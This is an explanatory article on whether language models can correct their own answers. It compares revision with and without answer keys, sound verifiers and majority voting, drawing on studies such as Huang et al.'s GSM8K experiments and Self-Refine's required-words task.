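# Self-correction by language models on tasks whose answers are easy to check

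## Self-correction and tasks whose answers are easy to check

In self-correction, a language model revises an answer that it or another language model wrote, at the time of use and with or without outside help. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. The obvious remedy is to give the finished answer back to the model, ask what is wrong with it, and ask for a better version. Researchers have tried this on arithmetic, computer code, trivia, dialogue, summaries and many other tasks. Some researchers report large gains, while others find that the second answer is no better than the first, or is worse.

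Some of the well-known successes of self-correction come from verifiable tasks, which are unusual in that anyone can tell from the task text alone whether an answer is right, without a reference answer (the known correct answer used for scoring). One example is writing a sentence that contains five given words, which anyone can check by looking for the words. Optimists take gains on such tasks as a sign that models can find and fix their own mistakes. Sceptics reply that the easy check serves as an answer key, and they expect little of the gain to remain on tasks that have no such check.

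### The loop and its sources of feedback

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024, split self-correction into three stages: an initial response, feedback on that response, and a refined response. (Some systems skip the written feedback and ask straight away for a new version.) Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, a system that checks answers with outside tools, write one turn of the loop as

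yᵢ₊₁ ~ P_M( · | ℘ ⊕ x ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ cᵢ )

Here x is the task, yᵢ the current answer, cᵢ the critique of it and ℘ the instructions in the prompt. The sign ⊕ joins pieces of text, and P_M is the probability that the model M assigns to each possible continuation. So the revised answer is a new sample from the same model, with no training in between, and the prompt now includes the old answer and the critique. If the new answer is better, either the added text helped or the new sample was better by chance.

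The critique can come from very different places. Take the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a model might first answer 8 + 8 + 7 + 4, which makes 27. (One solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.)

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without tools, labels or other outside information. If the correct sum is 27, for example, the model has to work that out itself, and its check may be wrong too.

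Outside tools or knowledge can be used to check the answer in place of the model's own review. For example, a calculator may return a number, a code interpreter an error message, or a search engine a page that contradicts the answer. The model still writes the revision, but with information it lacked the first time.

An oracle is a source that always indicates correctly whether an answer is right. In experiments, it is usually the reference answer, which the researchers use during revision as well as for scoring. An oracle need not provide any other information. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the model learns that its answer is wrong but not where the error is.

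A sound verifier is a program that never accepts a wrong answer. The ones in the main self-correction experiments also accept every right answer, so their verdicts match an oracle's exactly. For the Game of 24, the verifier is a few lines of arithmetic. An oracle needs a reference answer, which exists only if somebody has already solved the problem, but a sound verifier works from the task text, so a user can run it on a puzzle that nobody has solved yet. Results with a sound verifier can therefore apply directly to practical use, while results with an answer key are weak evidence about it.

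Neither kind of result shows what the model can do alone. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that an improvement with external feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise and correct its own mistakes.

### The survey's claim about verifiable tasks

Kamoi and colleagues sorted the published experiments by source of feedback. Models improved their answers when they had reliable outside feedback. When the feedback came from prompting the model to review its own answer, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing success on general tasks, once they excluded experiments that leaked the right answer or started from a needlessly weak first attempt. They concluded that models can revise well enough when given reliable feedback but mostly cannot produce that feedback themselves. Much of the field relies on the hypothesis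 that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, but this held only for certain tasks where checking is exceptionally easy.

Later work with oracles partly supports this. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 21% on hard competition mathematics at the first attempt and 47% when an oracle flagged its wrong answers for revision. But self-consistency, sampling several answers and returning the most common one, reached 38% with ten samples and no oracle. A fair part of the improvement from revision may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from skill at revising.

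In its section on external tools, the survey briefly discusses one of the exceptions, tasks whose responses are easy to verify even without external information. Its first example is a task from Self-Refine, an early self-correction system, which Kamoi and colleagues describe as writing a sentence that includes five specified words. The second is the Game of 24 as attempted by Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores many partial solutions and keeps the promising ones. Kamoi and colleagues expect self-correction to work well here because these tasks are "in the same situations as using strong external tools or the oracle information".

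That is an interpretation of other people's results, and the survey did not test it. The second example also fits poorly. As the survey acknowledges in a footnote, Tree of Thoughts is a generate-and-rank method, which produces several candidates and chooses among them without revising any. Its success can show that a checker picks well, but not that a model can revise its answers well.

A larger difficulty is that the comparison with an oracle conflates the existence of a check that needs only the task text with the model's ability to carry out that check without error. A model that reviews its own sentence needs both, but a programmer who writes a short script to look for five words needs only the check to exist, because the script will perform it perfectly every time.

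Language models can fail to check answers correctly even when checking is easy, as in graph colouring. The task is to colour the points of a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring only requires comparing the two ends of each line. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, gave GPT-4, then the leading OpenAI model, 100 correct colourings of small graphs with about 24 lines each, and it accepted two of them.

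To accept a correct colouring of 24 lines, a checker must get all 24 comparisons right. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it accepts 79% of correct colourings. At 95% it accepts 29%, and at 85% it accepts 2%, which is GPT-4's score. Real errors are surely not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the problem and doesn't model GPT-4. A colouring with several clashes is easier to judge, since finding any one of them is enough to reject it. False negatives, meaning rejections of right answers, can therefore become more common as problems grow, even when each step of the check is nearly perfect.

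GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may score higher. But its score shows that a model doesn't necessarily have an oracle for a task just because the task's answers are easy to check. Establishing that it does requires measuring each model on each task.

### What a check needs

The tasks in self-correction experiments differ a good deal in what it takes to confirm an answer.

| Task | What the check consists of | What it needs beyond the task text |
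|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Work out the expression; confirm that it uses each given number once | Nothing |
| Sentence with required words | Look for each word | Nothing for the words; a reader's judgement on whether the sentence makes sense |
| Graph colouring | Compare the two ends of every line; count the colours | Nothing for a proposed colouring; a search or proof for "it can't be done" |
| Boolean satisfiability | Confirm that the proposed true/false values satisfy every clause | Nothing for proposed values; a search or proof for "no values work" |
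| Sudoku | Confirm that each row, column and box holds each digit once, and that the printed digits are unchanged | Nothing |
| Code with tests | Run the program on the tests | A computer to run it, and the tests themselves if the task does not include them |
| Mathematics word problem | Compare the final number with the right one | The reference answer, or a second solution of the problem |
| Trivia question | Compare the answer with the facts | A source of facts, or a reliable memory |
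| Essay | Judge the quality; check any factual statements | A reader, plus sources for the facts; there is no single right answer |

Even when an answer is easy to check, the check may cover only part of the task. The survey describes the Game of 24 check as seeing whether the answer is 24. A checker that did only this would accept 4 × 6 no matter which four numbers were given. If the task is to write a sentence using five given words, a checker that looks only for the words would accept "River candle ladder bread whistle." A program can also pass all its tests and still fail on an input they don't include.

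Mathematics word problems cause the most confusion about which answers are easy to check, because computers score them automatically and by the thousand. Suppose a shop has three boxes of twelve eggs and five eggs break, leaving 31 whole eggs. Unlike a finished Sudoku, which can be checked against its rules, the answer 31 can be confirmed only by doing the sum again, and a model that misread the question once may misread it again in the same way. The scoring program can check the answer because somebody has already given it the correct one.

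Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes this point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to solve: a competition mathematics answer is trivial to check "if you have the answer key at hand". Without the key, he notes, some sums take as much work to check as to do, and his example is adding two 900-digit numbers. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* draws the same line, between problems that carry their own check, such as a coding task with its tests included, and problems that become checkable only through privileged information such as known answers. So automatic scoring is no guarantee that a task is verifiable in the sense that matters for self-correction. (Nor does "mathematics" belong wholly in one row. Anyone who doubts that 8,051 factors into 83 and 97 can multiply them.)

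The tasks at the bottom of the table are harder to check. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) left creative writing out of their experiments in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* because it has no formal notion of correctness, so critiques of the same text can vary widely. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

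### The argument from computational complexity

Much of the optimism about self-correction rests on a classical idea from computer science, that checking an answer may be easier than finding it. Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists roughly equate this with being quick. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that solves the hardest problems in NP, which are called NP-complete.

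Boolean satisfiability is the standard example. A formula consists of clauses such as (x or not y), (y or z), (not x or not z), and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Setting x and y to true and z to false makes all three true, as a glance at each clause confirms. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ possible choices, too many to try by hand, but checking any single choice still takes one pass through the clauses. Stav and colleagues call satisfiability a case of "extreme verifiability" for this reason.

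The NP argument, applied to language models, is that a model too weak to find an answer may still be able to recognise one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) still uses this argument to partly justify its training method. It compares a long deduction to a route through a network from the premises to the conclusion. Generating the deduction means finding a whole route, while verifying it means checking that the steps of a proposed route connect. This comparison shows less than the NP argument would, because an ordinary search program can find a route in time proportional to the network's size. Finding a route is therefore also quick, unless the network is too large to write down.

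The guarantee in NP is also one-sided, because it covers checking a proposed solution but not a claim that no solution exists. If a model proposes true/false values for a formula, anyone can test them against the clauses. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there are no values to test, and nobody knows a general way to give every such claim a short proof. Similarly, it is easy to check that a colouring has no clashes, but it may be harder to check that it uses the fewest possible colours. Rejecting one proposed solution also doesn't show whether another exists. If a model keeps revising its answer to an impossible problem, the check will correctly reject every attempt without ever indicating that the model should stop.

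A test in which every problem has a solution can't show how models handle problems that have none. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati used such a test: they computed in advance how many colours each graph needed and put that number in the task. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, included problems without solutions. They paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by a single edit, such as changing x to not x in one clause, and counted a model right only if it classified both correctly. Most of the models they studied were strongly biased towards answering "satisfiable", whatever the formula. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, though only about a fifth of its runs at the larger size finished in time.

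Even among tasks whose answers are easy to check, we can't predict from worst-case complexity which ones will be easy for a language model. Worst-case complexity describes how much more computation an algorithm needs, on the hardest inputs, as problems get larger without limit. The Game of 24 always uses four numbers, which allow at most 7,680 arrangements (24 orders, 5 ways to place brackets, 64 choices of operations). A computer can try them all in an instant, so if the puzzle is hard for a language model, the reason lies in how the model works.

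Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati make this objection most strongly. They argue that complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model if it works more by approximate retrieval from its training text than by running an algorithm. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Wu and colleagues gave twelve classical problems to five models without tools, and compared each problem's worst-case complexity with the average number of tokens the models wrote. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, never exceeded 0.22. For lists of 80 items, one large model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting, which is easy for any computer, than on subset sum, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP). Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting requires the model to write a long, exact list in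 which errors spread, while heuristics often solve subset sum. Their problems also came from a generator, and generated instances may be much easier than the worst case.

Complexity class does seem to matter on average, however. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) paired NP-complete problems with close relatives in P, such as colouring a graph with three colours and with two, and asked twelve models to write programs that solve them. Every model did worse on the NP-complete problems, where average accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 63.8% on the problems in P. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4% and 94.4%. Slow programs explain little of the gap, since allowing ten times the running time raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Crashes were the most common failure on those problems, and nearly half of them came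 from malformed or cut-off code. The gap may arise because harder problems call for longer and more intricate programs.

Both of those experiments measured solving, but the hope for self-correction depends on how well models check answers. A check consists of small mechanical steps, and a model's accuracy on such steps can depend on things that complexity theory ignores. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that it depends heavily on how probable the correct output is as a piece of text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an example from this line of work in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Any algorithm would do almost the same work in both cases. A model must also count to confirm that a colouring uses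 no more colours than allowed.

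## Mathematics problems with the answer key supplied

Mathematics word problems are not verifiable tasks, but several early experiments supplied the reference answer during revision, which gave the model a perfect check that a real user would not have. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same revision loop with and without the answer key to measure how much of the reported gain depended on it.

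### The same loop with and without the key

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023, on three sets of questions. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. CommonSenseQA contains everyday questions with five options each. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the models answered 100 of them from memory. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 on a random sample of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA.

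The model first answered the question. It was then prompted to review its answer for problems, and prompted again to write an improved answer based on those problems. With the answer key, a program compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped the process when they matched or after two rounds of review and revision. Without the key, every answer went through both rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

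| Model and condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, up to two rounds with the key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, one round without the key | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without the key | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, up to two rounds with the key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
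| GPT-4, one round without the key | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, two rounds without the key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

With the key, accuracy rose on every set. Without it, two rounds of revision left both models worse off on every set. (GPT-4's GSM8K figures rest on 200 questions, so its gain with the key is four questions and its loss without the key is thirteen.)

The answer key made this difference only by determining when revision stopped. The model kept a correct answer instead of revising it again, so accuracy could not fall, however bad the reviews were.

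The answer key prevents a model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one during review. Review helped GPT-3.5 on a problem that asks what gift bags cost at $2 each for a party with 16 invited guests, allowing 0.75 bags per guest because a quarter of them won't come. The model first subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18, then corrected this in review and gave the right answer, $24. Another problem asks how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but in review it wrongly identified a mistake and changed its answer to $37.50. With the key, the loop would have stopped at $75.

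GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that self-correction most needs a way to prevent models from replacing right answers with wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also offer an intuitive explanation. If the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be the best the model can do, and a request to find problems adds no information about the question and may push the model away from that answer. This argument seems too broad, because extra working before the answer adds no outside information either, yet it often helps. The point about the first prompt holds up better. Huang and colleagues found that one well-known success, on a task with required words, was due to a weak first prompt.

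### Why multiple choice inflates the gain

The largest gain in the table is GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8 to 89.7, and random guessing could produce most of it. If the options are A to E and the model wrongly picks B, the answer key rules out B, and a random guess among the other four is right one time in four. If that guess is also wrong, the next is right one time in three. Two guesses therefore correct half of all wrong first answers on average, and four guesses correct all of them.

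Huang and colleagues calculated this guesser's score. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it reaches 87.9% after two rounds, close to the model's own 89.7%. Starting from GPT-4's, it reaches 91.0%, well above the 85.5% GPT-4 scored by reviewing its answers. GPT-4 corrected about 19% of its errors, while guessing would have corrected 50%. One likely reason is that a model can repeat an option that has already been marked wrong, which the guesser never does. In the extreme case of a yes-or-no question, one rejection leaves only the correct answer.

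GSM8K problems are not multiple choice, so a random guess would almost never be right. The 35% of wrong answers that GPT-3.5 corrected there with the answer key are therefore better evidence of some ability to revise. However, fresh attempts at the same problems would also have produced some right answers. Stechly and colleagues tested that alternative on puzzles with a sound verifier.

Without the key, GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score halved in a single round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question and so give a model plausible alternatives when it is told to find problems with its choice. Multiple choice doesn't always have this effect. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six newer models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-form versions, with up to five rounds of revision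 and no key. The models seldom changed their multiple-choice answers, even when their first choice was wrong. They changed free-form answers more often, which helped in the first round or two and hurt later. GPT-3.5's drop in 2023 probably had more to do with the model and the instruction to find problems than with the format. With the key, eliminating options would help any model that avoids rejected answers, because fewer options remain to guess from.

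### The gain from one round

A short calculation shows how a checker's errors affect accuracy after revision. Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The checker, which may be the model itself, accepts a wrong answer with probability a (the false positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability b (the false negative rate). The model revises only the rejected answers. A revision corrects a rejected wrong answer with probability r and keeps a rejected right answer right with probability s.

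A share 1 − p of the first answers is wrong. The checker rejects a fraction 1 − a of these and revision repairs a fraction r of the rejected ones, which adds (1 − p)(1 − a)r to accuracy. Among the right answers, a share p, the checker rejects a fraction b, and revision spoils a fraction 1 − s of those. Subtracting the losses gives

gain = (1 − p)(1 − a)r − p·b·(1 − s)

For example, a model with p = 0.75 would get 300 of 400 questions right and 100 wrong. With a = 0.5, the checker rejects 50 of the wrong answers, and with r = 0.3, revision corrects 15 of them. With b = 0.2, the checker also rejects 60 of the right answers, and with s = 0.5, revision spoils 30 of those. The net loss is 15 questions, or 3.75 percentage points. Replacing the checker with an answer key makes a = b = 0 and leaves the model's skill at revising unchanged. All 100 wrong answers and no right ones are then rejected,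 and revision corrects 30, a gain of 7.5 points.

In this example, false negatives (right answers that the checker rejects) reduce the gain more than missed wrong answers do. If the checker caught every wrong answer but still rejected a fifth of the right ones, 30 repairs would offset 30 losses, leaving no gain. If it accepted every right answer but still missed half of the wrong ones, the gain would be 3.75 points. False negatives can be common even on tasks that look easy to check. GPT-4, for example, rejected 98 of 100 correct graph colourings.

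A more accurate model needs a more reliable checker to benefit from revision. With the other numbers unchanged, revision breaks even at a false negative rate of 10% when the model starts at 75% accuracy. When it starts at 95%, the break-even rate is about 1.6%, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

(The formula simplifies one thing. A weak checker may catch mainly the obvious errors, which are also the easiest to repair. A key sends the hard ones back for revision too, so r may fall when the key replaces the checker, and the real gain may be smaller than 7.5 points.)

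Researchers can apply the formula without observing the checker's verdicts by measuring the share of right answers that survive revision, which corresponds to 1 − b(1 − s), and the share of wrong answers that are corrected, which corresponds to (1 − a)r. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both for eleven models in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 95.6% of its right answers and corrected 33.8% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 81.3% to 84.0%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, largely because it had few errors to correct.

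Revision without a key therefore raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in one experiment and lowered it in the other. Yang and colleagues simply asked the question again, whereas Huang and colleagues told the model to find problems with its answer. Yang and colleagues showed how much the prompt can matter with Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. When they pressed it to criticise its answers, the share of right GSM8K answers it kept fell from 91.7% to 77.7%, while the share of errors it repaired rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%. By the formula, revision then lowers accuracy by 2 points instead of raising it by 7. Huang and colleagues tried other prompts and saw no improvement. They add that searching for a prompt that works on a given test brings in outside information, and that the same effort could go into improving the first prompt.

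The same two rates determine accuracy over many rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the limit for a single question, assuming the rates stay constant and the model sees only its latest answer. If each round corrects a wrong answer with probability c and changes a right one to a wrong one with probability h, the chance of a right answer approaches c ÷ (c + h). The imperfect checker above has c = 0.15 and h = 0.10, so if these rates applied to every question, accuracy would fall from 75% towards 60%. With an answer key, h is zero and the limit is 100%, provided the model has some chance of correcting each error. When the loop uses a key, a gain that keeps growing with more rounds is therefore weak evidence of skill.

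### Voting at the same cost

Revision also takes more model calls than a single answer. Two rounds without the key took five calls, which a user could instead use for self-consistency.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and then revise their own. Huang and colleagues compared this method with self-consistency, which takes a simple vote among a model's answers. On GSM8K, with nine responses each, debate scored 83.0%, which was better than a single answer, but self-consistency scored 88.2%.

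Later experiments mostly agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates debate into voting and communication, and attributes most of the gain to the voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a test of small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, but had no advantage over a majority vote over nine independent samples with the same budget. On CommonSenseQA, the vote beat debate by 2.3 points. The debaters repaired more answers than they spoiled, nearly all of them in the first exchange. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), however, cites a study in which debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points with equal compute, though the difference was within the study's margin of uncertainty.

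The benefit of debate may not come from communication. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate between agents with having each agent revise its answers alone, on a hard set of general-knowledge questions. Revising alone worked as well as debate or better for all three models tested, and both methods clearly beat a single answer.

The best recent case for revision over voting comes from Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*. They sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put each solution through four rounds of critique and revision, and then took a vote. Compared with a plain vote of eight on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 79.0% to 81.6%, and that of a general model with 1.5 billion parameters from 29.4% to 58.0%. But each round added three texts per solution,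 so the method generated 104 texts per problem, while the plain vote generated eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the two methods using equal compute. They argue that extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning. That may be true, but they could have tested it with a vote over a hundred samples. Removing the written critique while keeping the revisions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points for the larger model and 2.4 for the smaller one, so finding errors explicitly accounts for little of the improvement.

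### What newer models do

GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are now outdated, and GSM8K is too easy to distinguish between strong models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeated the version of the experiment that withholds the answer key on newer models, with mixed results.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, built CorrectBench, which compares eleven self-correction methods on samples of about 100 questions per dataset. One of the methods, RCI, is the loop that Huang and colleagues had rerun. Without an answer key, it raised average accuracy across several models from 86.5% to 87.0% on GSM8K but lowered it from 80.0% to 76.3% on CommonSenseQA. The loop no longer causes the large losses seen in 2023, but there is little reason left to use it.

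Other methods did better on GSM8K. Self-Refine reached 91.7%, and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that test its own draft, reached 92.2%. But asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer gave 92.0%, so revision added almost nothing beyond what a better first prompt would have. Revision helped more on harder competition mathematics, where Self-Refine scored 81.8%, compared with 75.1% for the plain first answer and 72.6% for step-by-step reasoning. The largest reported gain, from 18.6% to 40.7% on graduate-level science questions, is somewhat suspect because guessing earns 25% on those questions in their usual four-option form. The first answers may have been marked wrong partly because of their format.

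Tie and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On AQUA, a set of algebra questions, the model repaired 36% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8% of its right ones. They present these as good rates, but the model already got 81.3% of AQUA right at the first attempt, so the formula gives a gain of only about a quarter of a percentage point.

A larger survey of open models came to a similar result. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them, and revision lowered GSM8K accuracy in 10 of 28 cases. The biggest gain, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, says little about reasoning. Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for that model's predecessor, so many of the failed first answers were probably cut short or badly formatted. The case of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model,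 is more informative. It got 1,220 of the 1,319 problems right, and revision then repaired 27 errors and spoiled 31 right answers. That is a repair rate of 27% and a spoiling rate of only 2.5%, and the model still lost four questions. An answer key would have prevented all 31 losses. (About half of its solutions hit a length limit, so the result may not hold for solutions that run to their natural end.)

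Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a reasoning model, trained to write long working before it answers, and that working often includes checks. Tie and colleagues found that an added revision loop gave such models little further benefit. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the working in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every place where a possible final answer appeared, and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections only confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

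So reasoning models do seem to gain a little accuracy on these problems by correcting themselves without a key. That gain may understate their ability to self-correct, because it doesn't include slips that a model catches before its first answer. The training experiments of Kang and colleagues fit this reading. They trained two ordinary models on solutions that contained either one candidate answer or six. The six-answer versions raised final accuracy by about 4 points, of which only 0.3 came from later correction and the rest from better first answers.

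Older models corrected themselves poorly partly because they overlooked errors in their own text that they would have corrected in a user's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. On average, fourteen models without reasoning training corrected the errors 64.5% less often in their own text than in the user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. But when Tsui took errors that models had actually made and missed, and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Relabelling errors as the user's therefore helps models catch real mistakes much less than it helps them catch planted ones.

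Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect when they moved a wrong intermediate claim from a model's own reasoning into a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Explicit rejections of the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve settings of 30 problems each. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. The effect was weaker in reasoning models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, for example, already rejected 77% of the wrong claims in its own reasoning, and moving them elsewhere made no significant difference.

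## Sentences that must contain given words

The best-known success of self-correction on a verifiable task is an experiment by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues in *Self-Refine* (2023). They gave three OpenAI models long lists of words to use in a text, then had each model find and add the words it had missed. One model's score tripled. Unlike in the mathematics experiments, the models had no answer key. They didn't need one because the list of words is part of the task.

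The task is a harder version of CommonGen, in which a model receives three to five everyday concepts, such as "boat", "harbour" and "quay", and writes a sentence that uses them all. Madaan and colleagues increased the number to between 20 and 30. They scored each text by its coverage, the percentage of the given concepts that appear in it. Kamoi and colleagues describe the task as having five words, but only the worked examples in the prompts are that short. With longer lists, a first draft is much more likely to need revision. If a model includes each word 95% of the time, independently, it completes 77% of five-word lists but only 21% of thirty-word lists.

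### Three prompts and a stopping rule

Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts, for drafting, feedback and revision. With M for the model, x for the task, p for a prompt and ‖ for joining pieces of text, the steps are

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

The model writes a draft y₀, then feedback fb₀ on that draft, then a new version y₁, and so on. Every earlier draft and its feedback stay in the revision prompt so the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four) or when the feedback indicates that no more changes are needed. The model's latest version is the final output.

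Suppose the required words are lantern, bridge, soup, violin, snow and ticket, and the draft is "She carried a lantern across the bridge in the snow." The feedback should list soup, violin and ticket as missing and note that the sentence makes sense. The model might then write "With a violin on her back and a ticket in her pocket, she carried a lantern across the bridge in the snow to buy soup." The second round of feedback lists no missing words, so the loop ends.

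The model decides when the text is complete, so a missing word that it overlooks stays missing. On this task the loop also has no safeguard against a revision that adds two of the required words and drops five. A few lines of code could prevent both problems by counting the required words in each version and keeping the version with the most.

The code would need a little care, because in the prompts' worked examples "creating" counts as a use of "create" and "hanging" as a use of "hang". One example also includes a wrong check, which the prompt presents to the model as a good one. The required words are animal, catch, horse, lasso and ride, and the feedback correctly lists "animal" as missing from a sentence about a cowboy who catches a horse. The next version also lacks "animal", but the feedback lists nothing as missing, and the example ends there.

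### The reported gains

Madaan and colleagues ran the same loop on six other tasks, including the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The table gives coverage for the required-words task and the percentage of correct answers for math. The last column shows results when an outside source told the model which of its math answers were wrong.

| Model | Words, draft | Words, revised | Mathematics, draft | Mathematics, revised | Mathematics, revised with errors flagged |
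|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT | 44.0 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

("GPT-3.5" here is an older model, text-davinci-003. The "ChatGPT" of this table is an early version of the model that Huang and colleagues call GPT-3.5.)

Coverage rose by 9 to 30 points, though GPT-3.5's gain was not statistically significant. The first round raised average coverage from 29.0% to 40.3%, more than half of the total improvement, and two more rounds brought it to 49.7%. Madaan and colleagues suggest that a long list gives a model many chances to miss a word at first and add it later, and that many different texts would be acceptable.

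On mathematics the same loop achieved almost nothing, because the models rarely identified their errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if every answer it criticised was wrong, it must have accepted about three-quarters of its wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues write that the gains on mathematics exceed 5% when an outside source identifies the wrong answers. But the gains in their own scores are smaller, at 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.9 for GPT-4.

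They also read 35 unsuccessful revisions of mathematics and code, and in all but 6% of them the feedback was at fault, because it pointed to the wrong place or proposed the wrong fix. This is the pattern that the optimistic reading of verifiable tasks predicts: models revise well once they know what is wrong, and a missing word is much easier to identify than a faulty step in a calculation. (Good feedback isn't always enough. Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, often repeated its draft even when the researchers supplied correct feedback.)

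The scores for the first drafts are odd, however, because GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, used the fewest of the given words. Madaan and colleagues took such results as a sign that Self-Refine brings out abilities that a single answer doesn't show, but the first prompt is a simpler explanation.

### A better first prompt

The first prompt consists of ten worked examples, each with a list of concepts and a sentence, followed by the new list. It has no instruction to use every concept. The examples that Madaan and colleagues print each have five concepts and one sentence about as long as a photo caption. A model that imitates them will write one fairly short sentence, too short for 30 concepts. GPT-4 may have scored lowest because it imitated them most closely. Only the feedback prompt, which includes a question about which concepts are missing, makes it clear that all are required.

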